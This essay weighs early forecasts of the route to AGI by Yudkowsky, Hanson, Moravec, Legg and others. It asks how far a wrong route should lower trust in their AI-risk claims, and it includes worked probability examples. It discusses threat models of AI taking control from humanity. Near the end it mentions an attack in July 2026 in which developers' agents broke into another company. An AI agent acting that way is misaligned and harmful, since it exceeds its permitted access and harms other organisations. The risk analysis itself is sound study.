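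One reader reversed nearly every verdict, believing that hand-built symbolic AI is the slow but correct path, that language models are impressive toys, and that Hanson was therefore right about Cyc. 1a3orn had some doubts about whether predicting text would lead to AGI, but pointed out that speech recognition, game-playing programs and image models had all improved with more computing power too. The scoring assumes that these are steps towards AGI. That assumption looks safer after the results of 2026, though someone who rejects deep learning entirely can still reject the score.

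A more moderate commenter split the result, giving Yudkowsky the obvious advantage on very general designs and on AI arriving soon, and Hanson the advantage on computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their products to the world. This is fairer than a single overall score, although Yudkowsky's advantage on timing comes from leaving early dates open, not from forecasting one in the debate.

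### What Yudkowsky and Garfinkel concluded

Yudkowsky had said in late 2021 that history had matched his views better than Hanson's. He told Ngo that Hanson had not thought something like GPT-3 should exist, because Hanson expected separate training for each field. Yudkowsky remembered arguing that people have a part of the brain for vision but none for designing cars, which hints that one general design can learn many things. 1a3orn searched the book for the words "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find this argument. The book does contain a related claim, that a machine able to do biology research as well as a person could also learn many other jobs, but that claim is about how broad a human-level AI would be, not how simple.

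Yudkowsky also said in 2021 that deep learning had scaled and generalised "much faster and earlier" than the picture he had presented when arguing with Hanson. So he was claiming only to have been less wrong than Hanson about the route. He complained that people who share Hanson's outlook can always find some measure afterwards that makes progress look smooth. The complaint is fair, but his own memory of the car argument has a similar weakness, because he too was matching an old position to events that had already happened.

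Christiano answered by offering to bet on almost anything. He suggested forecasting measurable trends, such as spending on AI and where the profits would come from. Yudkowsky preferred that Christiano write down his predictions for the next five years so that people could check them later. The two had trouble finding a disagreement to bet on, partly because both predicted the near future by extending existing trends.

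In a 2022 discussion, someone was amazed that anybody could think a decade of deep learning had strongly vindicated Hanson. Garfinkel, who was sceptical of Yudkowsky's risk estimates, replied that he mostly didn't want to defend that view. He thought Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and too attached to the idea of many different modules, but closer to right about the importance of computing power and data. He found it hard to defend Yudkowsky's belief that a small team in a basement with mid-2000s computers could find some deep insights and build an AI that would take over the world. He said that, at the least, the arguments for this belief had not justified much confidence in it.

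Garfinkel and 1a3orn therefore agree fairly closely. Their criticism of Yudkowsky's basement project and Yudkowsky's criticism of Hanson's modules can both be correct, because neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had described a single general network that needed a vast amount of hardware and human writing.

### Moravec and Legg

The roboticist Moravec came much closer to describing a route. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves at the pace that researchers' hardware gets faster. He estimated that a program would need a billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second. He expected computers costing around $1,000 to reach that speed in the 2020s.

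Gwern rated Moravec "pretty good" in 2023, but thought he had downplayed training, overestimated progress in robotics and tended to expect things too early. The criticism about training is too strong. Moravec noted that small programs worked best when people wrote them carefully by hand, but that learning worked better for larger ones, which had too many settings for programmers to adjust. At the end of the 1980s, for example, programs that read printed text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, but by 1998 the best ones learned everything from examples.

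Moravec even predicted that big computers "at the factory" would learn from large training sets under human supervision, and that companies would then copy the results into many cheaper machines. Companies now train and distribute AI in much this way. Gwern has a point about the amount of computing, though. Moravec thought the factory computer might be 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's, or about 10^17 instructions per second. At that speed, the 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4 would have taken about six years.

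Moravec also misjudged how much people would spend on AI. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available, so AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. In March 1998 Hanson asked him whether his argument implied that people could speed up AI greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. AI companies later did something much like giving a few researchers supercomputers. The spending paid off because one trained model can serve millions of customers, which Moravec should have been able to infer from his own point about copying.

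He also expected machines to gain abilities in a different order. He proposed developing robots in stages that followed the evolution of the brain, because he thought conscious reasoning depended on much unconscious skill. Language models learned to converse and write programs without going through these stages.

Moravec's dates are harder to judge. Yudkowsky's 2021 essay says Moravec projected human-level AI for about 2010, but readers who checked Moravec's 1988 book said he expected a personal computer to match the brain only about forty years after its publication. Gwern's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) mentions his "vindication", but Gwern generated the questions quickly from a prompt, so the word may not be a considered judgement.

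Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was more specific about neural networks. He thought the cortex was the hardest part of the brain to imitate, and in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) he guessed that machine learning would produce something to fill its role within ten years. Deep belief networks, an early kind of network with many layers, were first on his list of candidates. He had also read that graphics cards could train them about 100 times faster than ordinary processors, three years before AlexNet made training on graphics cards famous. He thought roughly human-level AGI was most likely to arrive in about 2025, with an average estimate of 2028 and a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036.

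Gwern wrote that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning. Gwern added that even Legg had been half right by luck, since he relied on trends in computing power and on exciting discoveries about the brain that hardly anyone uses now. Legg's *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* only partly supports this. Legg thought studies of how the brain learns from reward had given AI designers useful hints. But he doubted that neuroscientists working on the cortex would be much help for at least five years, and he correctly expected the answer to come from machine learning.

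Legg wrote that computing power was unlikely to be the issue any more and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms, so he was not simply extending a hardware trend. His view seems closer to Yudkowsky's than to Moravec's, though he added that more computing power would help people search for algorithms and let them use less efficient ones.

*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk Legg had given in London five weeks earlier. Legg expected that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, the most promising would get access to the largest supercomputers, and nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI. This is close to what happened, and Yudkowsky would agree that nobody had such a theory. But one of Legg's main examples of progress was a program based on AIXI that had learned noughts and crosses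 and simple computer games, so he was not expecting progress from neural networks alone.

Two years later he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. Separate networks could do most of this by then, but no well-known system combined all four abilities. In 2023 he still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

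### Mainstream researchers and sceptics

Few mainstream researchers made public forecasts, so they are hard to include in the comparison. Legg wrote in 2009 that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence on the internet and left AGI out of their papers, for fear that colleagues would call them cranks. He said that people who followed both neuroscience and AI mostly shared his estimates, but admitted that he had probably asked an unrepresentative group. Shulman told him that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, disagreed very strongly, and Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right.

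Sceptics had some good reasons to expect neural networks to stall. Interest in them had collapsed in the 1960s, when nobody knew how to make them much larger, and revived in the 1980s with backpropagation. Even then, many people assumed that training would get stuck at a point where no small change to the weights helps, although a very different set of weights would work much better. This turned out to be much less of a problem in networks with far more weights than they seemed to need, which hardly anyone could try while computers were slow.

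One participant in a later discussion of scaling said they changed their mind on this point sometime between 2010 and 2014. So the evidence was becoming visible to specialists by the time Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. It was much weaker in 2008, when Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks, and far stronger by 2019, when Russell still said faster machines would not supply the breakthroughs AI needed.

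Mainstream AI researchers did better than Hanson on emulation, which none of the highly cited researchers in Bostrom and Müller's survey had picked. This doesn't show that they foresaw language models, and the sceptics who expected neural networks to stall did no better than Yudkowsky at predicting them.

### Who foresaw what

The table covers what people said before language models made the route obvious. Yudkowsky named Amodei as one of the few people with a good record. The entry for Amodei relies on how Yudkowsky and Gwern described his early views.

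| Writer | What held up | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Hardware sets the pace; large programs learn from examples on big machines, and companies copy the results | AI would wait for cheap hardware and develop through robots |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Typing in facts would fail; AI would be ahead of emulation | Progress would need a theory of intelligence but little hardware |
| Hanson, 2008–2011 | Computing power and human knowledge would matter a great deal | Cyc was promising; AI would need many separate modules |
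| Legg, 2009 | Networks with many layers would become powerful within about ten years; safety theory would lag behind | Studies of the brain's reward system would be an important guide |
| Bostrom, 2014 | AI would probably beat emulation; learning would be central | Mastery of language would come near the end |
| Amodei, before GPT-2 | Larger networks would keep improving | Networks would tend not to have goals of their own |

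Moravec and Legg are in this table largely because people looked for writers who had been right. If fifty writers had each picked one of Bostrom's five routes at random, about ten would have picked AI, and some of those would have mentioned neural networks. Both men gave reasons that still make sense, which is better than a lucky guess, but a fair comparison would also include everyone who reasoned the same way about an approach that failed.

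Vague wording causes at least as much trouble. One reader of 1a3orn's scoring distinguished forecasters from astrologers, whose skill is to write things that later sound like correct predictions. The reader suggested that if people still disagree about who was right after the evidence is in, the original claims may have been closer to astrology. An earlier critic had refused to accept Yudkowsky's claim of a good record because Yudkowsky had not given probabilities that anyone could score. Another participant pointed out that the same critic had welcomed Garfinkel's equally unscorable case that the record was bad.

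Legg's forecast of AGI is the easiest in the table to check, because he gave a range of dates with a probability. People may still disagree about whether it came true, and Legg himself expected sceptics to deny that human-level AI had arrived when it did.

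## How far should a wrong route lower trust in a writer's other claims?

Few early writers made forecasts as easy to check as Legg's dates. Readers deciding how far to trust these writers about danger have to rely on vaguer evidence, including how badly each one misjudged the route to AGI.

Deferring to someone means moving your estimate towards theirs because of who they are, apart from the arguments they give. A mistake about the route is a reason to defer less to the person who made it, but it doesn't refute their argument for danger unless that argument depends on the same mistaken belief. Yudkowsky's mistake in 2008 should lower general trust in him only modestly, because most well-informed people made it too. It should lower trust more in his claims about how suddenly AI will improve and how much people can learn from weaker systems, because those claims came from the same picture of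 intelligence as his expectations about the route.

A writer's past mistakes hardly matter when readers can check the argument for a new claim, but when the claim rests on the writer's intuition, that record is most of what readers have to go on. Yudkowsky has published his arguments at great length, but his near-certainty of disaster also rests on intuitions about how research goes, which other people find hard to check.

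### Garfinkel's case against extra deference

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that the most people could hope for was to "die with dignity". Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, replied that people should not defer to him about the level of risk any more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel gave six examples from Yudkowsky's record:

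| Subject | Garfinkel's criticism | Is it about the route to AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | In a text last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause extinction by default | No |
| His own AGI project | In 2001 he apparently expected his team's AI to pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Yes |
| The debate with Hanson | He was confident that a small team with little computing power would set off a sudden explosion in AI ability | Yes |
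| Early arguments for danger | He treated them as nearly decisive although they had large gaps | Partly, since they assumed a sudden explosion |
| Theorems about consistent preferences | He gave them too much weight as evidence of how AIs will behave | No |
| His record | He did not seem to take the earlier misses into account | No |

Yudkowsky's own AGI project is the most awkward example for him. In 2001 his institute was designing Flare, a programming language for writing a seed AI, and promised in its documentation that Flare would solve problems nobody could realistically solve in any other language. By 2005 he was telling would-be seed AI programmers that he had a deeper theory than the one he had published, and that it might let the project manage with fewer people. "The theory of AI is a lot easier than the practice," he wrote. He was judging his own work, so he couldn't plead unfamiliarity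 with the subject, as he might if he had misjudged a rival method. Garfinkel admitted that he had not properly read the technical papers and only suspected that they had aged badly.

Garfinkel objected mainly that Yudkowsky's reasons in the debate with Hanson were too weak for such an extreme forecast. One of those reasons was that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel was willing to accept that a program matching a person might need fewer than 10 million lines of code, but he answered that computing power could still be the main obstacle to building it. Language models have turned out much like this, since the programs that train them are fairly short but require enormous computation.

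Garfinkel recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments and did not conclude that they were wrong. He said that AI might plausibly deserve more attention than any other threat to humanity's survival. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still called extremely high. He warned that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky.

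After a long discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not done enough to support his main claim. Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel believed that Yudkowsky's bad forecasts at least cancelled out these reasons for giving his views extra weight, but he hadn't explained how to weigh the forecasts against the reasons. Garfinkel's examples are better evidence that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident than that he has no special insight.

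### Whether mistakes are the price of being early

Ngo, who had argued with Yudkowsky in the 2021 chat logs, called Garfinkel's main claim "transparently false". He considered Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject. He said most other people have no mixed record because they never made big claims, and "a mixed track record is the price of entry" to a new field. He agreed that one could make a good case that Yudkowsky was overconfident. He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, not what probability to give them.

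Garfinkel answered that someone can be unusually innovative without giving reliable probabilities. By 2022 the people in this discussion already took AI risk seriously, and they needed to know whether the chance of disaster was closer to 5% or 99%. He later compared Yudkowsky to the first person to take seriously the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory, who isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Someone can be early because they were too confident before there was enough evidence, and may then become attached to the theory. Garfinkel still thought that pioneers deserve somewhat more deference, other things being equal.

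Garfinkel has the better argument about the level of risk. Anyone who works on a new subject will make mistakes, but they can also say how unsure they are. Yudkowsky sometimes did this, as when he warned that the 2001 forecast for his own project was "only a guess". Ngo's argument is stronger for choosing what to study. Yudkowsky saw an important problem when few others did, which is a good reason to read him carefully even if his probabilities are too high.

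Ngo also pointed out that judging people by their old statements favours those who say little, since someone who never makes a bold claim leaves nothing embarrassing to quote. A person who reports a cautious average of other people's opinions may look well calibrated while adding no information, and if enough people do this, they end up deferring to one another. Garfinkel's own low estimate is hard to test in this way, since he said he was making no claim about how his record compared with Yudkowsky's.

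Counting the people who agree with a writer has a similar problem, because some of them may have been selected for agreeing. One participant suggested giving more weight to Soares's views, which are very similar to Yudkowsky's even though Soares came to the subject much later. Another replied that this wasn't much independent evidence, because Soares was unlikely to have become director of MIRI if he disagreed with Yudkowsky. Soares's agreement is still some evidence, because he understands the arguments well, but it is weaker evidence than agreement from someone with no connection to MIRI.

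### Whether the examples were fair

Another critic compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's old school essays. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he last updated the text, and may have been seventeen when he wrote the passage. On his website, he tells readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The critic claimed to be able to write an even more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism, the movement where the discussion took place.

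Garfinkel didn't accept the comparison. Very few people of that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it. The old forecast also closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one about AI. And Garfinkel had to rely partly on old examples, because newer forecasts about such technologies haven't had time to fail.

They also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had learned from these mistakes. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had written mostly about why he took so long to worry about alignment, and not about why his forecasts were overconfident. The critic pointed to a passage in Yudkowsky's December 2021 essay on forecasting AGI from biology, where he quotes "a certain teenaged futurist", meaning himself, who expected a seed AI by 2020 and a nanotechnology war before 2015. Yudkowsky credits his younger self with being plainly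 wrong and noticing it. He admits that the dates were wrong, but in the passage he doesn't ask whether his present confidence might have the same fault.

The way Garfinkel chose his examples is a more serious problem than their age. Anyone who has written as much as Yudkowsky will have made some bad forecasts, so six of them mean little unless comparable people would have fewer. Garfinkel later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists and got the impression that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career. He then picked the examples that came to mind. This method could have revealed a real pattern, but it can't show how unusual that pattern is. He also said that he might drop the example about theorems, because commenters had shown him a more favourable reading.

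Checking a fixed set of claims, such as those 1a3orn took from the book of the 2008 debate, is a better test. Yudkowsky looks somewhat worse than Hanson on those claims, but not hopeless.

### How much the choice matters

Ngo doubted that small changes in how much people defer to Yudkowsky would affect many decisions. If Yudkowsky gave his main claims twice the probability he should, that would be a serious error for a forecaster, but someone awarding research grants usually faces much larger uncertainties.

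Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the difference could be enormous. He had heard secondhand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. If that were right, preventing a pandemic that could end humanity would matter in only one future out of 10,000, because AI would kill everyone in the others. For someone who puts the chance at 50%, it would matter in half of them, making the same project 5,000 times as valuable. Shah later gave the figure less weight because a colleague of Yudkowsky's didn't think it was accurate, but the calculation shows why it matters whether the risk is very high or almost certain.

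Ngo proposed dividing resources among a few coherent views of the world and spending each share on what looks best under that view. He would give Yudkowsky's view perhaps 15% or 20%. This method doesn't require averaging Yudkowsky's probability of doom with anyone else's. Shah thought it was reasonable but said the shares would still matter, since reducing one from 50% to 30% would move a fifth of all the money. Ngo's proposal also doesn't help a reader who only wants to know how likely a disaster is.

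### Christiano's criticism

In June 2022 Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, and that no current plan for alignment was especially likely to work without a lot of changes. Christiano thought poorly of Yudkowsky's record but still accepted much of his case that AI is dangerous.

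Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's claims about how research works showed little knowledge of the history of science or experience of doing research. He mentioned that Yudkowsky had once bet, wrongly, that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, a particle they discovered in 2012, and had once expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry.

A later writer said Christiano had called the second of these a failed prediction. A reader objected that Christiano had applied the word "incorrectly" only to the Higgs boson. The writer agreed to change the wording, but maintained that Christiano had meant the expectation to count against Yudkowsky's judgement.

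The new wording is more accurate. Nobody has built AGI, so a small group could still do it first, but the forecast already looks bad because the leading systems come from companies with thousands of employees and enormous data centres. Christiano said elsewhere that the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less plausible than it had during Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. He added that Yudkowsky had made few predictions precise enough to score.

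Christiano thought Yudkowsky tended to identify something that mattered in the long run, then assert without much argument that it would matter soon. He called Yudkowsky's record "impossible to assess" because the predictions applied only from some later point, so existing evidence never seemed to contradict them. For example, Yudkowsky was fairly confident that nobody could train a powerful system by imitating human thought, because too much thinking happens below the surface. Christiano thought progress in language models had made this approach more likely to be competitive, with a chance of something like 50%. He suspected that Yudkowsky should have lost some credit for this prediction, but said he couldn't tell.

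Christiano concluded that the dispute "really does just come down to the arguments". If two mathematicians have different intuitions about a theorem, and both developed them by proving similar theorems, they should settle the matter with a proof. He argued that if Yudkowsky's intuitions come from evidence instead, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions than people who don't share them, and he repeated his offer to compete with Yudkowsky.

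Christiano's advice works well for the parts of the case that people can write down. But nobody can yet prove what a superintelligence would want the way mathematicians prove theorems. Even careful readers will have to rely partly on somebody's judgement about which arguments are convincing, so writers' track records still matter a little.

### Whether the errors have a common cause

If a writer was wrong about the route to AGI because of a mistaken belief, other claims that rest on that belief are probably wrong too. Jacob Cannell argued in a LessWrong discussion that the dismissal of neural networks by Yudkowsky, MIRI and much of LessWrong was a strong sign of faulty beliefs, and that the same beliefs supported their usual conclusions about AI risk. If he is right, readers can't set Yudkowsky's record aside and trust his arguments, because the arguments contain the same errors.

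Cannell also rejected the defence that Yudkowsky never thought neural networks would fail and only considered other methods safer. He said this didn't help much "if no other paradigms ever had a chance". That is a fair reply to anyone who uses the defence to show that Yudkowsky judged the route well. Yudkowsky spent years on alternatives and encouraged others to do the same, which made sense only if they had some chance of winning. But even a 5% chance of replacing the likely method could be worth a career to someone who thinks that method will kill everyone. And the failure of MIRI's search doesn't prove that every alternative was hopeless from the start.

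Gwern disagreed that faulty beliefs explained who had spotted deep learning's potential. He said he had noticed it earlier because he followed the research much more closely, not because he was unusually immune to groupthink. He also still agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful neural networks would be unsafe. Legg expected deep networks to succeed and worried that nobody would have a safety theory in time. Both cases show that someone can be right about the route and still accept much of the case for danger. Cannell later explained that he was criticizing people who still took their main beliefs about machine learning from Yudkowsky's old essays rather than from the research.

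His charge has to be tested one belief at a time, because a mistake about neural networks undermines the case for risk only if the belief behind the mistake also supported that case.

In 2008, Yudkowsky doubted that neural networks would become intelligent, arguing that people can't get good results from something they don't understand. He now uses a similar argument to doubt that anyone can make them safe. The success of language models shows that the claim is too strong as a general rule. It may still be true of safety, because developers can easily see whether a model has become more capable but may not be able to see why it behaves well.

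Another is the belief that a few insights would produce a sudden jump in capability. It led Yudkowsky to expect a small team to win and supported his claim that people would have no time to correct mistakes. Garfinkel noted that in a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky listed rapid capability gains as one of three premises that together made unfriendly AI a critical problem. The critic who defended the nanotechnology text answered that it hardly matters whether the jump takes a week or a year. That may be true once a system is dangerous, but a year would give people much more time to study it and respond.

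*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, by Soares and Bensinger, reports that even Ngo had asked Yudkowsky whether his long focus on AI rewriting itself showed poor reasoning. By Yudkowsky's own account, his mistake about the route weakened one of his reasons for expecting disaster. He said he could now imagine companies scaling a system past human level without the self-improvement he had once thought necessary, which made it more plausible that AI would stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

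The belief that machine minds will be alien may also have affected both the route a writer expected and the writer's view of AI motives. Someone who thinks human text captures little of human thought will expect little from training on it, and will also doubt that such training could give a model anything like human motives. Christiano considered Yudkowsky "wildly overconfident" that AI systems would be very alien. Language models have since learned far more from text than such a person would have expected, which makes it more plausible that they have also learned something of people's motives. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a system can gain human skills without human motives.

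Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a capable machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gain power, without assuming a particular way to build one. Neither claim depends on any of these three beliefs. Cannell's charge is therefore much more convincing against the claims about speed, warning and control than against the idea that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be dangerous.

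### How much a miss should change an estimate

To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a reader who can't judge the arguments starts with a 50% chance that a writer's model of AI, his general picture of how it works and develops, is good. The writer claims that AI will cause a catastrophe. The reader thinks this claim is 50% likely to be true if the model is good and, going by other evidence, 10% likely if the model is poor. The overall chance is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10%, or 30%.

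The reader then learns that the writer was wrong about the route. Suppose writers with good models get the route wrong 60% of the time and writers with poor models 90% of the time. Among 100 writers, 30 of the 50 with good models and 45 of the 50 with poor models would get it wrong. So 30 of the 75 who got it wrong, or 40%, have good models. The chance of catastrophe becomes 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%, or 26%.

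The result depends heavily on how often people with good models make the same mistake:

| How often good models miss the route | Chance that this writer's model is good, after a miss | Chance that the risk claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 30% |
| 60% | 40% | 26% |
| 20% | 18% | 17% |

A wrong route is strong evidence that a writer's model is poor if good models rarely get the route wrong, but it is no evidence if good and poor models get it wrong equally often. Nobody can measure these rates directly, but the record of the writer's best-informed contemporaries gives some idea of them. In 2008, almost all of Yudkowsky's best-informed contemporaries underestimated neural networks, and even Moravec and Legg foresaw only parts of what happened. His case is therefore closer to the row for 60% than to the row for 20%.

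Yudkowsky's doubts in 2021 about stacking more layers are harder to excuse. GPT-3 had already appeared, and people such as Amodei had correctly predicted that larger networks would keep improving, so a good model should have been less likely to miss. But he may still be right that AGI needs something more. If good models miss 20% of the time and the reader is 80% sure that he missed, the chance of catastrophe should fall to about 23%, compared with 17% if the reader were certain.

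The risk estimate stays at 10% or higher in all of these cases, because the other evidence supports 10% without the writer's claims. A reader who would put the risk at 30% while ignoring Yudkowsky completely has no reason to go lower just because he was wrong about neural networks.

A reader who can check the argument should lower their estimate less, because they have their own reasons for it and depend less on the writer's reliability. Suppose they have studied the premises and think the claim is 35% likely if the writer's model is good and 25% likely if it is poor. The starting point is again 30%, but a miss now lowers it only to 29% if good models miss 60% of the time, or 27% if they miss 20% of the time. But if the reader finds that the argument depends on the mistaken belief about the route, they should lower their estimate for that reason, however reliable the writer is.

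### Applying the same test to optimists

Hanson's forecast that emulations would come first hasn't failed yet either, but it looks at least as doubtful as Yudkowsky's expectations. If misjudging the route counts against Yudkowsky's high estimate of risk, it should also count against Hanson's low one. To use illustrative figures again, suppose the risk is 2% if Hanson's model is good and 20% if it is poor. Someone who thinks these equally likely would put the risk at 11%. After a miss, the estimate would rise to about 13% if good models miss 60% of the time, and to about 17% if they miss 20% of the time.

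Leading AI researchers didn't share Hanson's hopes for emulation, which makes his mistake look slightly worse. But in 2008 he thought emulation only a little more likely than other routes, so his mistake should lower trust in his other claims less than a confident wrong forecast would.

Hanson's reasons for expecting little danger depend only partly on emulation. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) quotes his view that the next great economic transition would last roughly a decade, an estimate based on how long earlier ones took. He considered this plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal alignment problems. He also compared AI ventures to large organisations. These are much more capable than any individual, but competition keeps them tolerable. He argued that an occasional coup inside one venture wouldn't threaten humanity if each venture were a small part of the world. He applied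 this reasoning to both emulations and stranger kinds of AI.

According to the critique, past growth rates are no guide to an unprecedented technology, and aligning a group of people reveals little about aligning something far more intelligent than any group. Hanson answered in the discussion that his critic kept assuming a single dominant AI. He argued that such an AI would exist only after it had outgrown all its rivals, so its superior intelligence couldn't explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth. This is a good answer to the sudden takeover scenario, but it is less reassuring if many companies' systems share the same fault, or if a system behaves well until its owners depend on it.

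Hanson believes that abilities accumulate one small tool at a time, which supports both his forecast about emulation and his doubt that a single AI will get far ahead of the others. Language models count against that belief, but his doubt about a single AI has held up much better so far. His prediction about testing can also be checked directly. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that developers can discover a serious fault, but may do so only after their agents have broken into another company. The attack is better evidence about Hanson's view of risk than whether emulation succeeds.

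Drexler expected specialised services and thought they would make a single dangerous agent unnecessary. Companies now sell general models, so readers should trust that forecast less, but they should judge separately his later idea of using separate copies of a model to check one another. A wrong route matters most for sceptics who said there was no need to worry because neural networks would soon stall. If networks keep improving, these sceptics lose their main reason for reassurance and some credibility. Optimists who expect developers to find and fix dangerous faults can still be right.
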